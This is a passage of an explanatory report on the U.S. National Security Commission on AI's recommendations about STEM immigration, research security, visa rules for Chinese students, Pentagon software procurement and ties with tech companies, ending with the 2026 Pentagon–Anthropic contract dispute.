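The Commission treated immigration as part of the competition with China. VentureBeat noted that its final report called immigration a "national security imperative". The Commission's detailed plan, set out in *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021), would give a green card (permanent residence) to anyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at an accredited American university, had a job offer in the field and passed a security check. These green cards would not count against any national or overall limit. Congress would also double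 the yearly number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000.

Other proposals were meant to help people whom the existing visas served badly. The Commission wanted new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies. It also wanted to widen the O-1 visa for "extraordinary" talent, because officials judged applicants largely by academic criteria and so tended to miss excellent engineers in industry. Finally, it wanted to make it easier for workers waiting for a green card to change employers.

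The Commission admitted that green cards for all STEM doctorates were a bold idea, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. One benefit it listed was that the offer would "force China into a dilemma on their domestic front". China would have to either keep sending its best students abroad, knowing that most would not return, or keep them at home and lose the training.

### The protective measures

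NSCAI's plan for universities relied mostly on collecting and sharing information. It asked Congress to pass the Academic Research Protection Act, a 2020 bill that would have created a national commission on research protection and a clearinghouse for unclassified intelligence about threats to universities. The bill had already lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2021, so a member would have had to reintroduce it. The Commission also wanted to add to the bill a single grant application process and database for all federal agencies that fund research, which would make it fairly easy to catch a scientist who told one agency about a post in China but hid it from another.

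A new university-based research-integrity centre would help institutions vet foreign partners and would carry out its own investigations. Congress would amend the Foreign Agents Registration Act to require anyone recruiting Americans for a foreign talent programme to register as a foreign agent, though the scientists they approached would not have to register.

The Director of National Intelligence would also publish a searchable database of institutions with a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or cyber espionage. Its main use would be to expose aliases. Institutions could appeal against being listed, and recruiters against having to register. The Commission plainly wanted the database to reveal military ties as well, but the stated test for listing was past misconduct, so a military laboratory with a clean record might not appear.

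The last measure was a special visa review for advanced students and researchers with ties to research institutions affiliated with foreign military or intelligence organisations. Anyone who deliberately hid such a tie would face a ban on entry. The Commission meant this review to update an existing rule.

### Proclamation 10043

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have had links to an organisation that "implements or supports" MCF. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) explains that a link can be past or present study, employment, funding, or research on the organisation's behalf, and that undergraduates and people in fields that would not contribute to MCF are exempt. The proclamation does not specify which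 organisations or fields count.

Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore had to guess how widely it applied. They assumed that it covered 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and that every STEM field counted. The universities' own employment reports suggested that about 2,850 of their 2019 graduates went straight on to study in the United States. Others would have come after working for a few years. The researchers estimated, with low confidence, that there would be 3,000 to 5,000 refusals a year, equal to 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start American STEM graduate programmes each year. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months.

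Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many PhD graduates the United States would lose under a ban of this kind. In 2017, 546 people who earned American PhDs had bachelor's degrees from those 11 universities. If they stayed at the rate the Commission cited, about 460 to 490 of them remained in the United States. The ban would have kept them out along with the 55 to 80 who left.

### One applicant under both rules

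Suppose a graduate of Beihang University in Beijing has a place on an American doctoral programme in computer vision. Beihang is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", civilian universities with strong historical ties to the PLA and the arms industry, and it has been on the Entity List since 2001. The graduate studied there for four years and never worked on a military project.

Under the proclamation, a consular officer would almost certainly refuse the visa, even if the applicant's personal record is clean. The applicant is a graduate student, has studied at a university that very probably counts as supporting MCF, and works in a field with obvious military uses.

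Under the Commission's rule, the Beihang degree would trigger a review, in which an officer could ask who supervised the applicant's research and who paid for it. The officer might well grant the visa if the applicant had only taken courses, but should refuse it if the applicant had worked on missile guidance. An applicant who was admitted and finished the doctorate could get a green card under chapter 10 after a job offer and a second security check.

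The two rules also differ in the nationalities they cover. The proclamation applies only to Chinese nationals, so it would not cover a Russian from a military institute, but the Commission's review would if the government designated Russia a country of concern. In principle, the proclamation would cover a Chinese applicant from an ordinary university who had worked in a PLA-funded laboratory, but an officer who relied on a list of universities would miss the connection. The Commission's reviewer would also miss it without good information about individual laboratories.

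### Kania and Laskai's objection

The proclamation defines MCF as Chinese action "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai object in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that this describes technology transfer in general, whereas MCF is mainly an attempt to repair China's own defence industry. Many people with no visible link to MCF also take technology out of the United States, so a rule aimed at MCF can turn away harmless students and miss thieves. Kania and Laskai warn that visa refusals could come to look arbitrary.

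Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, called MCF a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States.

The Commission's approach avoids most of this objection. Its review would examine each person's ties to military and intelligence bodies and does not depend on any definition of MCF. Disclosure rules and cybersecurity would deal with the routes that a visa officer cannot see. But "affiliated" could prove nearly as vague as "implements or supports". CNAS counted several hundred Chinese universities that take military money, teach military students, do defence research or have set up programmes for these purposes. If all of them counted as affiliated, consular officers would have to review a large share of China's graduates. The Commission also proposed a right of appeal for institutions and recruiters but not for visa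 applicants, so refusals could still look arbitrary to applicants.

### What the government adopted

The government went furthest on disclosure. Congress had already required fuller disclosure of foreign funding in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which NSCAI praised, and the president ordered agencies in a January 2021 memorandum to standardise their rules. In February 2024 the White House science office told them to adopt common forms. Congress also went beyond the registration of recruiters by barring scientists who belong to "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

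The same law led to a centre similar to the research-integrity centre that the Commission proposed. In July 2024 the National Science Foundation announced the SECURE Center, led by the University of Washington, and an analytics partner led by Texas A&M University. The two were to share $67 million over five years. The SECURE Center gives universities information and tools for judging risk, but it lacks the investigative role that the Commission proposed.

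Visa policy did not follow the Commission's advice. The Biden administration kept Proclamation 10043 and did not replace it with case-by-case review.

### The China Initiative and its effects

The Justice Department had started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related crimes, in November 2018. Several of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to China and involved no charge of spying, and some failed. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers accused of hiding military ties. In January 2022 they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom they had accused of concealing links to China. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the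 initiative's name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving would not necessarily leave.

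In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues compared the careers of ethnically Chinese students and scientists with those of others as US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American PhD programme, and those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The researchers also found that anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent.

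These data end before the proclamation and cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of tariffs, visa delays or general hostility. Still, they suggest that the larger loss came from students who never arrived, whom stay rates do not count.

### Pentagon-funded research

The Select Committee's 2025 report addressed the opposite danger, that the rules were still too loose. It found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had collaborators in China. More than 700 of them involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry, including some of the Seven Sons.

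A joint paper does not prove that anyone passed on a secret, and the work was open enough to publish. The report also does not show how many of the Chinese partners learned something they could not have read in a journal. Its findings on administration are more persuasive. Pentagon funding offices did not share risk assessments with each other, even about the same researcher, and some could not see their own organisation's grant records. The department had no common portal for grant proposals and did not check on grants after awarding them. The Commission's single grant database was meant to fix this kind of problem, but more than four years later the Pentagon did not have one even for itself.

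The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a much blunter remedy in his SAFE Research Act. It would deny federal STEM funding to researchers who work with risky organisations under an adversary's control, and Pentagon funding to whole universities that partner with those organisations. One professor's collaboration could therefore put funding for a university's unrelated defence research at risk. The House included the measure in its annual defence bill, but the final law of December 2025 did not include it.

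### Visas and talent since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. The Party has about 100 million members, so this test could cover far more people than either the proclamation or the Commission's review. Three months later President Trump said the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. *Espionage 101*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, opposed the idea, arguing that Beijing uses students to collect technology, partly for MCF. Both announcements differed from the Commission's plan, which would have set no target for numbers and examined each applicant's military ties.

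The Chapter 10 recommendations that needed no new law fared best. In 2021 the Biden administration revived a rule that lets foreign entrepreneurs stay to build a company, and in 2022 it issued clearer O-1 guidance for scientists and engineers. Congress did not act on the larger proposals. In October 2025 the limit on employment-based green cards was still 140,000 a year, and most of these went to workers' spouses and children (Neufeld 2025, *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*).

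Temporary work visas became harder for some people to get. Employers were already registering for more than three times as many H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, as the government could issue. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications, initially for a year, though officials later exempted most foreign graduates already in the United States. From early 2026 the H-1B lottery favoured higher-paid jobs, which probably helps AI engineers in industry more than university researchers.

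In July 2026 the National Security Policy Center (2026) found that foreign graduates with AI-related degrees still had few ways to stay in the United States. They could enter the H-1B lottery or join a green card queue that might last ten years or longer. Under the Commission's plan, doctoral graduates with job offers could have avoided both.

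## Closer ties between the Pentagon and American companies

The Commission also wanted the American military to make better use of technology American companies were already building. During the Cold War, defence research produced stealth aircraft and satellite navigation a generation ahead of anything on sale, and defence money helped create the internet and advanced microchips. AI, by contrast, has mostly moved from companies to the armed forces. In its interim report, the Commission described a government "in perpetual catch-up mode", trying to fit commercial software into computer systems that were sometimes decades old.

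### Two weeks of coding and a year of waiting

The Pentagon's purchasing system suits large hardware with a long, predictable development schedule, but AI software needs frequent changes. In NSCAI's example of software going through this system, programmers might build an application in two weeks. They could then wait more than six months for permission to share the data it needs, another six to twelve months for permission to run it on an existing network, and several months for each update.

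If those steps follow one another, the application first runs at least 12 to 18 months after work begins, and coding takes up at most about 4 percent of that time. Doubling the programmers' speed would save one week, while handling the two approvals at the same time would save at least six months. Delays to updates may do more damage in the long run. If each update takes three months, a company that revises its software every two weeks will produce about six new versions before the military receives one.

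The Commission's interviews with military and intelligence staff suggested that policy and process caused such delays, and that the technology rarely did. It also described four hypothetical companies to show why commercial firms avoided the Pentagon. The first gives up because a contract commonly takes two years to close, while a start-up needs cash within about 12 months. The second wins a $750,000 pilot contract within 60 days, through a legal route that bypasses normal purchasing rules, and delivers a working prototype a year later. Nobody buys it, because programme managers plan their budgets years ahead and have no money set aside. The third makes a $1 million sale, but other parts of the Pentagon never hear of the product or cannot run it. The fourth represents companies that never try to sell to the Pentagon, often because their investors advise against it.

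The second company matters most for judging later reforms because it got its first contract quickly and still failed. Faster pilot contracts alone would not have helped it.

### What the Commission refused to copy

China's government appears able to simply order reluctant companies to help. NSCAI counted this among the authoritarian advantages it advised against copying, along with state-backed "national champions" and a willingness to field systems without the safeguards democracies require. It also expected China's advantage in data to shrink as algorithms improved and artificially generated data became more useful.

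The Commission proposed a "shared sense of responsibility" between officials and business leaders instead. Companies would help the government spot technical trends, respond to foreign threats and find willing experts. The government would set clear standards for responsible use and rebuild trust by being more open. Trust was a problem at the time. In 2018, Google had decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video, after thousands of employees protested.

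In the January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI wrote that American technology firms "are not instruments of state power" and that most AI progress should stay with companies and universities. It thought that even the largest firms could not match China's resources on their own, and called for a "hybrid approach" that combined public and private efforts. The Commission never explained what should happen if a company refused to allow a use that the government considered lawful and necessary.

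### Money, prototypes and staff

In its October 2020 interim report, NSCAI proposed giving the Pentagon's research chief a dedicated fund to move promising AI projects from the laboratory into use when no programme had yet budgeted for them. Small businesses with successful prototypes would get more money and earlier contact with military users. An "AI Catalyst Initiative" would pair private researchers with those users for several years. The Commission presented the research measures as a way to strengthen the "triangular alliance" of government, universities and industry that had developed during the Cold War.

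The final report set 2025 as the deadline for an AI-ready military. FedScoop reported that the draft's second chapter called for a common digital infrastructure across the Pentagon by the same year. *AI and Warfare*, NSCAI's summary of chapter 3, called for two steps by the end of 2021, setting performance goals for AI readiness and designing a network that all the military services could use. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to raise its annual spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

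The Commission considered the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle. *Technical Talent in Government*, its summary of chapter 6, argued that experts stayed away less because of low pay than because they expected, often correctly, to lack modern tools and meaningful work. The Commission proposed Digital Corps inside government departments, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, to manage the careers of software specialists. A civilian reserve would bring in outside technologists for at least 38 days a year. A Digital Service Academy, similar to the military academies, would train civilian officials.

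The Commission rejected the idea of outsourcing all government software development. An agency that relies entirely on contractors for expertise eventually cannot tell whether their products are good. Keeping some development in-house would therefore make closer ties with companies safer, because officials would know enough to turn down a bad product.

### Was China ahead?

In its draft final report, the Commission called China a peer in some areas of AI and warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It did not claim that China already led in military AI. It argued more strongly that China had a central plan and a head start in carrying it out, while American efforts were scattered.

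Others disagreed about how well China's organisation worked. CNAS complained in January 2021 that American discussions sometimes treated MCF as already achieved. It read the Chinese leadership's forceful rhetoric as a sign that reform was going too slowly. Kania (2023), in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, expected MCF to fall short of seamless integration but still called it a critical enabler. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, judged that it had accelerated the PLA's modernisation. These views are compatible, but they rest on comparisons with China's own past or ambitions, and judging whether China was ahead requires a comparison with the United States.

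In April 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who had advised the Commission in 2019, proposed a measure of civil-military integration. It covers four channels: research and development, technology and know-how, infrastructure, and finance. Ding used the Soviet Union to validate it. The Soviet state owned both the arms factories and the civilian ones, but secrecy kept much military technology out of the civilian economy. This makes the case a useful check, because a measure that equated state control with integration would score the Soviet Union far too high.

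Sorting the evidence about China and the United States into these channels gives a mixed picture:

| Channel | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Defence agencies fund university and company research, including a $2 billion AI programme over five years | Leading technology companies support national AI laboratories |
| Technology and know-how | Long record of military inventions reaching industry, but slow adoption of commercial AI | Many small private firms now win AI contracts, though state groups dominate whole weapon systems |
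| Infrastructure | Outdated military networks that often cannot run commercial AI | Shipyards that build both commercial and naval vessels |
| Finance | Deep venture capital, but in 2019 most investors avoided firms focused on the Pentagon | Official rewards for firms that develop military products |

China probably had the advantage in shared shipyards, and the United States in research and private capital. Slow licensing in China and slow contracting in the United States hindered new suppliers. The comparison is rough because the evidence comes from different years and the channels have no common unit. Any such measure also counts connections between the civilian and military sectors, which may not produce better weapons.

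The Commission's case for reform holds largely regardless of whether China was ahead. An application that takes two weeks to build but more than a year to reach soldiers is a problem even if the PLA needs two years to field its own version. The supposed Chinese lead matters more to the argument about urgency and money, where critics saw a conflict of interest.

### Who stood to gain

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had an executive on the Commission and sold the cloud computing that a modern military would need. Schmidt, the chair, still held a large stake in Google's parent company. A frightening account of China could help justify spending that these firms would profit from.

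The argument gained force after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued for the Commission's records. In December 2019 a federal judge ruled that the Commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The papers it released included a May 2019 staff presentation on China's technology sector, which listed the advantages of Chinese companies, including government support and state demand for surveillance technology. The writer Naomi Klein argued in May 2020 that American technology executives were using fear of China to seek public money and looser limits on data for themselves.

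The presentation is weaker evidence than Klein suggested. A staff member who lists a rival's advantages may not be recommending them, and six months later the Commission publicly advised against copying them. Its advice also did not consistently favour the large companies, since it wanted the Pentagon to buy from small firms, build more software itself and train officials who could challenge suppliers.

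Schmidt defended the recommendations as "a distillation of hundreds and hundreds of experts", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The list of organisations consulted in 2019 includes critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, as well as Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, which sell software or drones to the military. The commissioners therefore heard other views, but they still had a financial interest.

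In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The award shows that these companies had a real financial interest in Pentagon spending, but it does not show that the Commission's advice was corrupt, because they were the country's main cloud providers and would have been the obvious bidders without the Commission. The conflict-of-interest objection applies most to the recommendations for large spending increases, because the need for $8 billion a year was harder to check than the length of an approval process.

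The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized the final report for strengthening a belief, already common in both parties, that the United States was in a technological contest with China. This objection does not depend on whether any commissioner owned shares.

### What the Pentagon adopted

Congress quickly adopted the Commission's early recommendation that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's main AI office, report to the deputy secretary of defense. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In August 2025 it moved that office under its research chief, and the office lost some of the direct access to senior leaders that the Commission had wanted.

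The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy commercial technology, also gained influence. In April 2023 it began reporting directly to the secretary of defense, and Congress raised its budget from less than $200 million for 2023 to nearly $1 billion for 2024, enough to take some prototypes further. But the Commission had warned in 2019 that the Pentagon relied too heavily on small special offices to get around its own rules, and expanding one of these offices does not change the rules for the rest of the department.

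The broader changes began in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a purchasing process designed for software the preferred route for new software programmes and told officials to use flexible contracts by default. The Pentagon then started Software Fast Track to shorten security reviews, which took six to twelve months in the Commission's example. In November Hegseth announced a wider overhaul that puts individual officials in charge of whole groups of related programmes, with more freedom to move money between them. If it works as intended, this could help the company with a finished prototype and no buyer. Faster contracts do not remove the separate obstacle of getting permission to share data.

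Spending is harder to compare with the Commission's target of $8 billion. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget, far below the target. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI together, but much of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles.

The staffing proposals have had less success. *Digital Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the idea of a training academy, but Congress did not create one. In June 2025 the Army did something loosely similar to the proposed civilian reserve when it commissioned four current or former technology executives, from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels. The Commission had imagined a much larger group of working specialists, and four senior executives add little to the government's own expertise.

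Contracts with AI developers grew faster. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened a website giving military and civilian staff access to Google's Gemini model. The leading AI companies had become willing suppliers, which was much of what the Commission had hoped for in 2019.

### The dispute with Anthropic

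Companies willing to supply the military can still object to particular uses. Anthropic's models were already running on classified military networks, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot depend on software whose maker might object. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry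 for national defence.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

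Cancelling the contract would not have made cooperation less voluntary, because any customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further by pressing other defence contractors to keep Anthropic's products out of their military work. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer still to the power over "ostensibly private companies" that the Commission had attributed to authoritarian states. Refusing now carried a penalty well beyond the loss of a contract, but cooperation remained voluntary. Anthropic could still refuse in public, keep serving other customers and sue the government, which a Chinese company in the same position could hardly do.

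The Commission had partly foreseen the government's side of this problem. In an appendix to its interim report, it recommended training more AI developers inside the government, partly because the government's relationship with some companies and universities "may not always be relied upon". These developers could not have built a replacement for Anthropic's models, but they could have made it easier for the Pentagon to switch to another company's.
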